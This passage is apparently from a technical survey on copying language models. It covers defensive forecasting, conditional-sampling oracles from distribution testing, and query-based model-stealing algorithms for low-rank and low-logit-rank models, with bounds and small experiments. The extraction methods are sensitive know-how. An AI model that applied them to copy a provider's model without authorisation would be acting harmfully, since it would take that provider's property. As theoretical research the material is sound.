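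The method, called defensive forecasting, corrects past mistakes. Suppose the outcomes are bits and the only test counts the 1s. The learner tracks the number of 1s so far minus the sum of its forecasts. If the difference is positive, it forecasts 1 with certainty, and otherwise it forecasts 0. The difference is then always 0 or 1, whatever the bits are. After a million rounds, the frequency of 1s in the forecasts matches the real frequency to within one in a million. But every forecast after the first just repeats the previous bit, so a learner can pass a test like this without any insight into the source.

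With more tests, the learner keeps a vector that records the accumulated error for each feature the tests can use. It draws its forecast from a distribution chosen so that, whatever the outcome, the expected next error has no positive component along this vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the vector then grows by at most a constant per round. After T rounds its length is of order √T, so the average error shrinks as 1/√T. This is the best possible rate, because even a learner that knew the true probabilities would see random deviations of this order.

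The class of tests can be infinite, as long as it forms a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions that are linear in some possibly infinite list of features. The tests may examine different things for different kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | What the tests may examine |
|---|---|
| One of d labels, such as tokens | The whole predicted distribution |
| A number between −1 and 1 | A fixed number of moments, such as the mean and the mean square |
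| A vector of length at most 1 | The mean and the covariances |

In the language example, the features are a fixed network's numerical summary of the text so far, and each test weighs these features differently for each possible next token. If the summary and the test's weights both have length at most 1, the average gap after a million tokens is at most 0.004.

Farina and Perdomo present this as the first efficient method that covers infinite classes of tests for outcomes with more than two values. The total running time grows at worst as the square of the number of rounds, and nearly linearly when the list of features is finite and of moderate length. It also grows polynomially with the number of labels, which matters for language models because even quadratic growth would mean 2.5 billion steps per token for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

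The method's distributions aren't guaranteed to be close to the true ones, and with adversarial outcomes there may be no true ones. Its guarantee also applies only while the learner keeps seeing real outcomes. A copier could run it on a stream of the original's text, but the theorem doesn't cover the text the program writes after the stream ends. Cao and Vempala's guarantee likewise compares continuations of up to k tokens that start from real prefixes.

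### When passing the tests is enough

Any program that uses a copy and ends in success or failure is itself a test. Suppose a company uses a model to draft replies to customers, and a second program checks whether each reply solves the problem. If the copy's success rate were 10 percentage points lower than the original's, the checker would be a test with an advantage of 0.1. So if no test of the checker's size has an advantage that large, switching to the copy lowers the success rate by less than 10 points. The same argument applies to a human reader if an efficient program could do whatever the reader does.

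Small differences between a copy and the real data can add up when a test looks at many samples. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a predictor passes all single-sample tests of a given size with error ε/m, it also passes tests of the same size that look at m samples with error ε, provided that the tests can query the predictor and prepare with real data. The proof replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, one at a time, and each replacement changes the result by at most ε/m. If a user will judge the copy on 1,000 outputs together and wants a gap of at most 0.1, the single-sample error should be at most 0.0001.

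Indistinguishability also helps with decisions. Farina and Perdomo cite results showing that a predictor passing suitable tests does well on many loss functions at once, so people who weigh errors differently can all rely on it.

With limited data, passing a smaller class of tests may also be a better goal than overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues consider a system that detects obstacles for a self-driving car. If dangerous obstacles appear in fewer than 1% of images, a system with an overall error of 1% could miss all of them. The researchers argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a gap of at most 0.01 on the tests that matter can be preferable to one where both are 0.1. To choose such tests, the user must know in advance which mistakes matter.

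### Abilities that the tests miss

Suppose a model answers every x with f_k(x), and a door lock that holds the key k opens when given the right answer. A copy that answers with random bits fools anyone who only reads its transcripts, but it almost certainly never opens the door. The argument in the previous section fails here because using the model involves a lock that holds the key. A copier who wants the copy to open the door has to include tests that use the key, and can't run them without it.

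A copy may also fail a test that becomes available later. The copy of the hidden coin that prints only squares would fail as soon as someone factored N. Dwork and colleagues discuss a similar problem that arises when testers gain new information. A person's genome may identify them uniquely but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan, so a predictor that uses only genomes may pass every test based on genomes, then fail when testers obtain bank records. They suggest continuing the correction procedure from the existing predictor with the new data and new tests. The same squared-error argument bounds the number of significant corrections. This helps a developer who can still collect real outcomes, but not someone who copied a model that is no longer available.

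These definitions can also miss failures on rare prompts, because they all average over individuals or prefixes that the real source produces. If a type of prompt appears in one text in a million, a copy that always gets it wrong changes the acceptance probability of any single-text test by at most one in a million because of those errors. But some users may send only that type of prompt. Testing the copy for that use requires a separate average over those prompts, or an ε smaller than their frequency.

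Dwork and colleagues' construction shows that a learner can end up with a model with errors that efficient inspection cannot detect. In the door lock example, however, a tester who can still query the original can simply give it and the copy the same x and compare the answers. A copy that used a pseudorandom function with its own key would give consistent answers but still fail this test immediately.

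## What does a copier gain from choosing prompts or seeing probabilities?

A copier who can query the original model, or see its probabilities, can solve some learning problems that are infeasible from collected text alone. The gain can be large for noisy parities. To copy a noisy parity source with 1,000 random bits, a secret subset S and a noise rate of 0.1, the copier needs only S and the noise rate.

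### One target under four kinds of access

A copier with only passive text faces the LPN problem. About 1,900 strings contain enough information to identify S, but the fastest attack estimated earlier would take about 2¹³⁵ steps.

Suppose the copier has logs that record the probability the source gave each bit. The first 1,000 bits all have probability 0.5, so their probabilities give no information about S. The last bit has probability 0.9 if it matches the true parity and 0.1 if noise flipped it. The copier can therefore correct every flipped bit and find S by Gaussian elimination.

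Elimination succeeds once S is the only subset that fits all the corrected labels. A wrong subset fits the label of each random string with probability 1/2, so it fits all m labels with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them fits all m labels is below 2^(1000−m), which is less than one in a thousand for 1,010 strings.

A copier who sees only text but can choose prefixes doesn't need elimination. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* describes the method. The copier submits 1,000 bits that are all 0 except for a 1 at position j, and asks the source for the last bit. The true parity is 1 if j belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The answer is right 90% of the time, so the copier asks repeatedly and takes the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority of m answers is wrong with probability at most

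$$e^{-2m(0.9-0.5)^2}=e^{-0.32m}.$$

All 1,000 positions will be right with at least 99% probability if each vote fails with probability at most 10⁻⁵. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with 36 answers per position, or 36,000 queries in total, though an exact calculation shows that 19 answers per position are enough. The same answers give the noise rate to within about 0.002, so the finished copy is within about 0.002 of the original in total variation distance.

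Random prefixes are enough, as long as the copier can ask about the same one repeatedly. It could ask 36 times about each of 1,010 random prefixes, take the majority answer for each, and then use elimination. In passive text the same 1,000 bits never appear twice, so the copier has no repeated answers to take a majority of.

A copier that can choose prefixes and see probabilities can learn whether a position is in S with one query, so 1,000 queries are enough to find S. No method can always succeed with fewer, because each answer has only two possible values and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

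| Access | Strings or queries | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Passive text | 1,900 in principle | No feasible method known |
| Passive text with probabilities | 1,010 | Correct the labels, then elimination |
| Chosen prefixes, text only | 36,000 | Majority vote for each position |
| Chosen prefixes with probabilities | 1,000 | One query for each position |

Noise affects the two kinds of extra access differently. At a noise rate of 0.49, the voting method would need about 58,000 answers per position, but a copier that sees probabilities would need no more answers than before. Setting the temperature to zero, if the interface allows it, would also remove the noise, since the source would always give the more likely last bit. The copier would then need 1,000 queries and no probabilities.

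If LPN is hard, no efficient program can simulate either kind of extra access from passive text, because such a program could use the methods above to find S. Researchers have used this example to justify giving learners queries. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) shows that a simple class of recurrent networks can produce noisy parities, which makes the class hard to learn from samples, and gives an efficient algorithm for learning it with logit queries.

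Probabilities help so much here because noise is the only obstacle. If a source answers yes or no by a fixed rule with no randomness, every answer has probability 1, so seeing the probabilities adds nothing to seeing the answers. Choosing the inputs can still help. Angluin's algorithm learns any small finite automaton, a machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it, by querying strings it chooses. Learning the same machines from random examples is as hard as some cryptographic problems.

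### Where conditional sampling came from

The copier who chooses prefixes uses about nineteen times as many strings as the passive learner needs in principle. Its queries save computation rather than data, although conditional sampling was originally a way to save data.

Conditional sampling comes from distribution testing, which asks whether an unknown distribution has some property or is far from every distribution that has it. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2012), in *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing*, and Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012), in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, independently proposed an oracle that takes any set of outcomes and returns a random draw from the distribution restricted to that set.

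The simplest problem is to check whether a distribution over N outcomes is uniform. A tester with only ordinary samples needs on the order of √N of them, or about a million when N is 10¹². The difficulty is in telling the uniform distribution from one that is uniform over a random half of the outcomes. Samples from the two look the same until some outcome repeats, and repeats are unlikely before about √N draws.

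Conditional samples make these two cases easy to tell apart. The tester draws an outcome i from the distribution, picks another outcome j uniformly from the full list, and requests ten draws restricted to the pair. Under the uniform distribution, each draw is equally likely to return i or j. If the distribution covers only half the outcomes, there is a 50% chance that j lies outside that half, and then every draw returns i. The tester repeats this for ten pairs and rejects uniformity if all ten draws return i for any pair. This takes 110 draws in total for any N, and the probability of either kind of mistake is at most about 1%.

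Chakraborty and colleagues apply this to a lottery machine that mixes numbered balls and releases one. An inspector who can load any subset of the balls can check whether the machine is fair, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of balls.

Canonne and colleagues compare the two kinds of sampling on four problems. In the table, ε is the total variation distance that the tester must detect, except in the last row, where it is the accuracy of the estimate. The table omits constants and some logarithmic factors.

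| Question | Ordinary samples | Conditional samples |
|---|---|---|
| Is the distribution uniform? | √N/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Does it equal a known distribution? | √N/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Are two unknown distributions equal? | At least N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) | (log N)⁵/ε⁴ |
| How far is it from uniform? | N/(ε² log N) | 1/ε²⁰ |

The last entry doesn't depend on N, but at ε = 0.1 it is 10²⁰, which improves on ordinary sampling only when there are more than about 10¹⁹ outcomes. Later work improved some of the other entries. According to *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017), about 1/ε² conditional samples are enough to compare a distribution with a known one, and the number needed to compare two unknown distributions grows only as log log N. Some properties don't benefit, including one constructed by Chakraborty and colleagues that takes on the order of N samples to test even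 with conditional queries.

These testers can restrict the distribution to any set, while a language model's user can only fix a prefix. Canonne and colleagues prove that a tester limited to intervals needs at least on the order of log N/log log N queries to check uniformity, which is about 100 for strings of 1,000 bits and grows with their length. The same bound applies to a copier limited to prefixes, because the strings that share a prefix form an interval in alphabetical order.

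Distribution testers can also be given access to probabilities. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014) gives the tester random samples and the exact probability of any outcome it names. Onak and Sun (2018), in *Probability–Revealing Samples*, study samples that each come with their own probability, like the strings in a log. *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022) notes that access to the probability of any named outcome is stronger in general, because the tester can ask about outcomes that never appeared in its samples.

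Learning theorists later adopted the conditional oracle to study copying models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* notes that a copier uses the oracle to avoid computational hardness, whereas most earlier work used it to reduce the number of samples.

### Estimating probabilities from repeated samples

A copier who can choose prefixes can get ordinary samples by leaving the prefix empty, and can estimate probabilities by sampling many continuations of the same prefix and counting how often each token comes next. Suppose the next token is "the" with probability 0.3. Over 10,000 draws, the observed frequency typically differs from 0.3 by √(0.3 × 0.7/10,000) ≈ 0.005. The typical error after m draws is at most 1/(2√m), so halving it takes four times as many draws.

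Estimating probabilities by sampling works badly for rare tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁵ has a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 draws. If it appears once, the estimate is 10⁻⁴, ten times too high. Estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around ten million draws, but only one query if the interface shows the probability.

The copier also has to assign probabilities to tokens that never appear. Giving them probability zero makes the KL divergence from the original infinite if any of them is possible. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* instead raises each estimate to at least ε/(10d)², where d is the number of tokens and ε is the allowed error in total variation distance for each next token. With 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The unseen tokens then add almost nothing to the total variation distance, but the natural logarithms of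 their estimated probabilities can be badly wrong, by about 19 for a token whose true probability is 10⁻⁵.

Some algorithms can tolerate such errors, but they matter to an algorithm that uses logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* measures each token's logit relative to the average log probability over the whole vocabulary. After 10,000 draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least 40,000 tokens are unseen, so counting can't estimate that average.

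A copier who sees the full list of next-token probabilities can generate a 1,000-token text from them in 1,000 queries. If the interface lists only the 20 most likely tokens, the copier can't tell how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

### Estimating the probability of a whole string

By the chain rule, a copier can estimate a string's probability by estimating the probability of each token given the ones before it, then multiplying. If it made a fresh estimate each time it met the same prefix, the probabilities of the possible next tokens might not sum to 1, and its answers wouldn't describe any single distribution. The copier therefore stores its first estimate for each prefix and reuses it. A string of 1,000 bits requires estimates for only 1,000 prefixes, out of roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Chakraborty and colleagues built an early version of this method, and Canonne and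 colleagues had a related way of estimating probabilities.

Adar (2025), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, finds how many draws it takes. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and p̂ the frequency of 1s among m draws. The KL divergence of the estimate from the truth is at most

$$\frac{(\hat p-p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/m, so the expected divergence is at most 1/m, whatever p is. Divergences add along the string, so the expected total for n bits is at most n/m. With n = 1,000 and m = 100,000, that total is at most 0.01 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the expected total variation distance is at most about 0.07. Estimating the probability of one string this way takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million draws.

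Adar measures the divergence in the direction where estimating a probability as zero adds little to it. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite if the copier assigns probability zero to a bit value that it never saw but the original can produce.

The number of draws per string grows as n²/ε², where ε² is the allowed divergence. Adar shows that this is the best possible rate for estimating most strings' probabilities to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The proof applies only to strings of at least 4.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, so it doesn't rule out a method that needs fewer draws for strings of realistic length.

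This procedure answers questions about the original but doesn't copy it. Each new string has new prefixes, and the program has to query the original about them. If the original is withdrawn, the program can handle only the prefixes whose answers it has stored. A real copy has to compute the answers for new prefixes from the answers for old ones.

### Pseudorandom functions under all four kinds of access

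For noisy parities, a copier that knows the true parities of 1,000 well-chosen prefixes can compute all the others by addition. Pseudorandom functions have no such relationship between inputs that a copier could use, and they remain hard to copy under every kind of access in the table.

Suppose a source outputs a random string x followed by f_k(x), where f is a pseudorandom function and k is a secret key. Seeing the probabilities doesn't help a copier, because each bit of x has probability 1/2 given the bits before it, and each bit of f_k(x) has probability 1. Choosing prefixes lets the copier see f_k(x) for any x it likes, but a pseudorandom function is by definition secure against attackers who can do this.

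The earlier proof for passive samples therefore needs only a small change. Suppose an efficient copier could learn this source by choosing prefixes and seeing probabilities. An attacker could then run the copier and answer its queries as follows.

1. If the copier submits only part of x, fill in the rest at random, ask for the function's value there, and return both.
2. If the copier submits a complete x, ask for the value at x and return it.
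3. If the copier wants probabilities, report 1/2 for each bit of x, and 1 or 0 for each bit of the value, depending on whether it is correct.

The copier can't tell the attacker from the real source, and the attacker then uses the finished copy to pass the exam as before. A million queries cover only about 3 × 10⁻³³ of all 128-bit inputs, so a good copy almost always produces an input the copier never asked about.

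*On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) proves a related result in an idealised setting, without assuming that any function is pseudorandom. The setting has a public table of independent random values, with one row for each possible key and one column for each input. The learner sees some values from a secret key's row and has to predict another value in that row. It can look up any entry in the table, but it doesn't know which row belongs to the secret key.

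Because the rows are independent, a learner that looks at a wrong row learns only that it is wrong. To predict the new value, it must either find the right row or guess. With 128-bit keys and 2⁸⁰ lookups, the chance of finding the row is at most 2⁻⁴⁸. The proof covers inputs fixed in advance, but letting the learner choose them wouldn't help in this setting, because every entry in the secret row is equally random.

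A copier who knows which prompts will matter can still ask about those and store the answers in a table. With 128-bit inputs and values, a million pairs take 32 megabytes. The table gives the right answers for these inputs but does no better than random guessing on any other.

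## How can a low-rank language model be copied through queries?

A copier can learn noisy parities through queries because the answers for some prefixes determine the answers for all the others. Low rank generalizes this property, and every hidden Markov model (HMM) with few states has low rank.

### The rank of a distribution

Cutting a string of n tokens after its first t tokens gives a history h and a future f. For each t, the probabilities Pr[f | h] form a table with one column per history and one row per future. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, by Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang, defines a distribution as having rank r if none of these tables has rank above r. Each table then has at most r columns whose weighted sums produce all the others.

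An HMM with m states has rank at most m, because the past affects the future only through the current state:

$$\Pr[f\mid h]=\sum_{s=1}^{m}\Pr[\text{state } s\mid h]\;\Pr[f\mid \text{state } s].$$

Every column is therefore a mixture of the same m columns, but the rank can be much smaller than the number of states. An HMM that emits noisy parities on 1,000 bits has about 4,000 states, but only the running parity affects the future, so its rank is 2. A source that outputs a random 128-bit x followed by a pseudorandom function of x has rank on the order of 2¹²⁸, since nearly every x has a different future.

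The two-state HMM used earlier to illustrate spectral learning has rank 2. This table gives the probabilities of its third and fourth symbols after each possible pair of opening symbols.

| Future | After 00 | After 01 | After 10 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.507 | 0.354 | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| 01 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.242 |
| 11 | 0.122 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.311 |

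The column for 01 equals 0.376 times the column for 00 plus 0.624 times the column for 11. The column for 10 equals 0.629 times the column for 00 plus 0.371 times the column for 11. A copier who knows the future probabilities after 00 and 11 can therefore use these weights to compute those after 01 and 10.

To generate longer strings, the copy has to update these weights after every token. Suppose it has produced 01. The next symbol is 0 with probability 0.703 after 00 and 0.448 after 11, so after 01 the probability is 0.376 × 0.703 + 0.624 × 0.448 = 0.544. If the copy draws a 0, it multiplies each weight by the probability of 0 after the corresponding history and divides by 0.544. The future of 010 is then 0.486 times the future of 000 plus 0.514 times the future of 110.

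For strings of three symbols, the copier might have stored 000 and 111 as its basis, the histories from which it builds the rest. It then has to replace 110 with 0.519 times 000 plus 0.481 times 111, which gives 010 weights of 0.753 on 000 and 0.247 on 111. The copy can repeat these steps for any number of tokens. At each length it needs two histories, their next-symbol probabilities, and the weights for their four one-symbol extensions, and it never has to work out the hidden states.

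### Finding a basis from exact probabilities

The copier doesn't know in advance which histories to store. Kakade and colleagues solve this problem with a generalization of Angluin's L* algorithm for finite automata, assuming an oracle that returns the exact probability of any continuation of any prefix.

L* keeps a table with a row for each stored prefix and a column for each stored ending. Each entry records whether the target automaton accepts the prefix followed by the ending, so two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. L* builds an automaton from the table and looks for a string that this automaton classifies wrongly. Such a string contains a prefix that leads to a state missing from the table. A target with m states can produce at most m different rows, so L* soon stops finding new ones.

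In the generalization, the entries are probabilities, and a history counts as new only if its column isn't a weighted sum of the stored columns.

1. For each length, store a few histories and a few futures, and ask the oracle for the probability of each stored future after each stored history.
2. Solve linear equations to find the change of basis for each token. This gives a complete, possibly wrong, copy.
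3. Draw strings from the original. For each prefix of each string, compare the copy's probabilities for the stored futures with the true ones.
4. If they differ, find the first token at which the copy goes wrong. Store the text before that token as a new history, store the token followed by the mispredicted future as a new future, and start again.

Every mismatch raises the rank of one of the stored tables by one. These ranks can't exceed r, so there are at most rn mismatches, or 2,000 for a rank-2 distribution over strings of 1,000 bits. A copy that passes the comparison on enough random strings is probably close to the original in total variation distance. Kakade and colleagues prove this for distributions of any rank over binary strings, with a running time polynomial in r, n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

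### The fidelity condition

A copier who sees only sampled text has to estimate the probabilities, and solving the linear equations can greatly magnify the errors in those estimates. For example, when a noisy parity source has 100 random bits still to come, any particular future has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The columns for two histories with opposite parities differ in every entry, but the table's singular values are only around 10⁻¹⁵, so tiny errors in the estimates would overwhelm the difference.

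Kakade and colleagues rescale the equations to avoid this. They divide by each future's average probability over the basis histories, which gives a small matrix with one entry for each pair of basis histories:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_f \frac{\Pr[f\mid b_i]\,\Pr[f\mid b_j]}{\bar p(f)}.$$

Here b₁, b₂, … are the basis histories and p̄(f) is the average probability of f. In the parity example with 10% noise, the diagonal entries of G are 1.64 and the others are 0.36, however many random bits remain. The eigenvalues are 2 and 1.28, so small errors in G have little effect. The copier can estimate each entry by sampling futures and averaging ratios of probabilities.

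This rescaling doesn't help every distribution. A distribution has fidelity Δ if, for every length, some basis of at most 1/Δ histories gives a similar matrix whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is at least Δ. That matrix covers all histories, each weighted by its probability. When a distribution has fidelity Δ, a random sample of histories works as a basis, and the copier needs time polynomial in 1/Δ, the rank, the length, the number of tokens and 1/ε.

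Noisy parities have high fidelity, and so do the HMMs that earlier algorithms could learn from passive samples. Some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity, but Kakade and colleagues found no evidence that these are hard to copy through queries. Low fidelity can also occur in sources that are trivial to copy. If two hidden states emit 0 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5000001, the history barely affects the future and the fidelity is tiny, but fair coin flips approximate the source closely. Kakade and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could learn every low-rank distribution from conditional samples.

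### Copying any low-rank distribution from sampled text

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, by Liu and Moitra, gives an algorithm that copies a low-rank language model through conditional queries. For a model of rank r over strings of n tokens from a vocabulary of size d, and any η between 0 and 1, the number of queries and the running time are polynomial in r, d, n and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm outputs a program that samples from a distribution within total variation distance η of the original. The program generates each string in time polynomial in r, d, n and log(1/η), without further queries.

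The algorithm starts with the stored next-token estimates from the previous section, which define a distribution close to the original. The exact-probability algorithm of Kakade and colleagues would still fail on this distribution. Random errors in the estimates generally give the tables a high rank, so the exact-probability algorithm would keep finding new columns.

Liu and Moitra therefore look for a small set of histories whose columns can be combined, using only small weights, to approximate the columns of the others. In the two-state example, the columns for 01 and 10 give the other two exactly, but the column for 00 is 2.47 times the column for 10 minus 1.47 times the column for 01. An error of 0.01 in both columns could become an error of 0.039 in the column for 00. A basis of two histories with nearly identical futures could require weights in the thousands. With 00 and 11 as the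 basis, all the weights lie between 0 and 1.

A barycentric spanner is a set of vectors that produces all the others with weights between −1 and 1. One always exists, because the r columns that span the largest volume (for r = 2, the largest parallelogram) form one. If some other column needed a weight of 3 on one of these columns, swapping the two would triple the volume, but the volume is already the largest possible.

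The copier can't examine every history, so it samples polynomially many from the original model and finds an approximate spanner among them. This spanner may fail for histories that the sample missed, but those have low total probability, so the copy rarely produces them.

The columns are also too long to store. Halfway through a string of 1,000 bits, each has 2⁵⁰⁰ entries. The copier instead samples m futures and keeps only their rows. It draws each future by picking one of its k sampled histories at random and asking the model for a continuation. It then divides each entry by m times the probability of drawing that future. This makes up for the missing rows, so that for any weighted sum of columns, the sum of the absolute values of the entries stays the same on average. None of the k histories makes a future more than k times as likely as their average does. This limits how much any single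 row can contribute, so polynomially many rows are enough.

For each position, the finished copy stores up to r histories, where r is the rank, along with their next-token probabilities and shortened columns for these histories and all their one-token extensions. With rank 4,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 200 million extensions per position, or 200 billion for a text of 1,000 tokens. The number of queries can therefore be enormous even though the theorem bounds it by a polynomial.

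### Why errors would multiply

If the copier computes every change of basis in advance, as in the two-state example, both the weights and their errors can in general grow exponentially with the length of the text, because each step multiplies the current weights by estimated numbers. To prevent this, the copy has to go back to small weights after every token.

Suppose that after some token the correct future distribution is z, but the copy has a slightly wrong distribution w. The set K of distributions the copy can produce with small weights is known, and z is in K or very close to it, but z itself is unknown. If error is measured in total variation distance, replacing w with the closest member of K can double it.

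Suppose there are four possible futures and w gives each of them probability 0.25. Let z = (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25) and z′ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20), and let K contain z, z′ and all mixtures of the two. Every member of K is at total variation distance 0.05 from w, so the copy might choose z′, which is at distance 0.10 from the correct answer z. If the error doubled like this at every token, an initial error of one in a million would grow to about 1 after 20 tokens.

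Liu and Moitra instead choose the member z* of K with the smallest KL divergence from w. In the example, z* is the midpoint (0.275, 0.225, 0.275, 0.225). The KL divergence of the copy's distribution from z falls from 0.0101 nats to 0.0051. This works in general, because for any convex set K (one that contains all mixtures of its members),

$$\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,z^*)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,w)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in } K.$$

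Projecting therefore can't increase the error, whichever member of K is correct. Each step adds only a small error γ, which comes from the shortened columns.

These additions don't compound. KL divergence adds up token by token, so any divergence in the next token is subtracted from what remains for later tokens, and the total for the whole string is at most about nγ. With n = 1,000 and γ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.001 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to about 0.02. The full proof uses a modified KL divergence, because weighted sums with negative weights can give some futures a negative probability.

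The copy has to solve a convex optimization problem for every token it generates. Liu and Moitra point out that this extra computation at generation time gives a provable improvement here. The copy computes next-token probabilities, so it can also estimate the probability of a given string.

### Why language models need a different notion of rank

Real language models have far too high a rank for this theorem to be useful. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, explains that different prompts lead to almost entirely different continuations, so the columns hardly overlap and no column is a weighted sum of the others.

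An alternative definition of rank uses logits, measured relative to the average log probability over the vocabulary. A logit matrix has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token y. Each entry is the logit of y after h followed by f. A model has logit rank r if every such matrix has rank at most r.

A source could output 100 random bits and then repeat them, copying each bit correctly with probability 0.99. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings of original bits gives a distribution over the repeated bits, and none of these distributions is a weighted sum of the others, so the source's distribution has rank 2¹⁰⁰. But the logits for the jth repeated bit depend only on the jth original bit. If we write the original bits as +1 and −1, every logit is a constant times one of these 100 bits, so the logit rank is 100.

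Low rank doesn't imply low logit rank either, because logarithms don't preserve weighted sums. The two-state HMM has rank 2, but its logit rank is at least 3 even for strings of four symbols.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows that a model over strings of fixed length has logit rank at most r exactly when a recurrent network of the following kind can produce it. The network's memory is a list of r numbers. At each step, the network multiplies this list by a matrix to get the next-token logits, draws a token, and updates the list with another matrix that depends on the token. A memory of two numbers is enough to produce noisy parities.

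### Copying with logit queries

To copy a model with low logit rank, an algorithm submits prefixes and receives the log probability of every possible next token after each one. The algorithm in the October 2025 paper requires a logit rank of exactly r, while the December paper also covers models whose logit rank is only approximately low. If a rank-r matrix matches the logits with average error ε, the copy's total variation distance from the original is at most a polynomial in ε, r, n and d. This bound is useful only if ε is small enough to offset the factors of r, n and d.

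The copier again stores a basis of histories, but it combines their logits instead of their probabilities. It can't rely on sampled text, because logits depend on tokens too rare to appear. For example, suppose there are two tokens whose logits differ by 40 after one history and by 20 after another. The less likely token has probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the first history and 2 × 10⁻⁹ after the second, so a million samples from each would almost certainly look identical. But if the copier later multiplies these logits by 1/40, the more likely token gets probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

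Choosing rows by sampling futures, as Liu and Moitra do, fails for the same reason. Golowich, Liu and Shetty instead add futures to the table when the copy makes mistakes, much as L* does. The copier draws strings from the original and checks the copy's predictions of the logits along them. If a prediction is wrong, the copier adds the corresponding future and starts again. Each new future must reveal a direction that the earlier ones didn't cover well, and there are only r dimensions. A standard result, the elliptical potential lemma, therefore limits the additions to about r per position, up to logarithmic factors.

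The KL projection must also be replaced, because it is no longer a convex problem when written in terms of logits. Instead, each time the copy generates a token, it solves a linear program to jointly recompute the weights for every position so far. The program requires the weights at neighbouring positions to agree and keeps each weight below a fixed limit.

For a model with exactly low logit rank, the number of queries is at most of order

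$$\frac{n^{13}\,r^4\,d}{\varepsilon^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where ε is now the total variation distance allowed for the copy. With 100 tokens of text, logit rank 100, a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10⁴². The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice. Golowich, Liu and Shetty ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. Their copy, with rank 4,000, produced readable text with mistakes such as "One day was a little girl".

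The logit algorithm has another advantage for copying real models. Liu and Moitra's algorithm may query strings that the original would almost never produce, where an approximate low-rank structure could fail. The logit algorithm only queries strings made by joining pieces of two strings drawn from the original, with at most one token replaced in between, so the low-rank approximation only has to be accurate on prefixes of this kind.

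### Do trained models have low logit rank?

The October paper measured logit matrices for five language models with one to seven billion parameters: Llama, Mamba, Gemma and two sizes of OLMo. The researchers took up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from text such as Wikipedia articles. For each future, they used the logits of the 50 most likely next tokens. They then calculated the singular values, which show how much of the matrix each additional dimension accounts for.

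The ith singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most matrices. A matrix's total squared size is the sum of its squared singular values. This sum converges if α is above 1/2, so a fixed rank can reach a given relative error however large the matrix grows, whereas if α is below 1/2, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. The measured α barely changed with smaller matrices. It was about 0.374 for an untrained OLMo model, so the faster decay seems to come from training, and it appeared early in training.

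However, an exponent just above 1/2 is weak evidence for copying. For the larger OLMo model, α was about 0.536, so the relative error shrinks as r^(−0.036). Halving that error would take about 200 million times the rank, if the pattern continued that far.

The December paper measured the average error in the logits, which is closer to what its theorem requires. For OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, the error fell as about r^(−0.1) as the rank r increased from 5 to 500. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. The theorem requires the error to fall as a much higher power of 1/r, and Golowich, Liu and Shetty acknowledge that the measured error falls too slowly. They believe that low logit rank is still the most realistic assumption under which anyone has proved that copying is efficient.

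A generation experiment in the October paper gives more direct evidence that the structure is useful. The researchers expressed each of 50 target prompts from Wikipedia as a weighted sum of prompts from a large set of nonsense prompts, made by shuffling tokens. To generate a continuation of a target, they queried the model only on the nonsense prompts, each followed by the text so far, and combined the logits with the same weights.

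Over 15 tokens, the resulting distributions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. Weights fitted only to the logits of the first token worked much worse after that token, so the method depends on structure in longer futures. But computing the weights required querying the model on the target prompts followed by various futures. The experiment shows that different prompts are related in a simple way, but not how to find the relation for a new prompt without querying the model on that prompt.

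### Recovering the output layer

A transformer's design gives it a simpler kind of low-rank structure. It turns each prefix into a list of, for example, 4,096 numbers, and multiplies this list by an output matrix with one row per token to get the next-token logits. Its logit vectors therefore all lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

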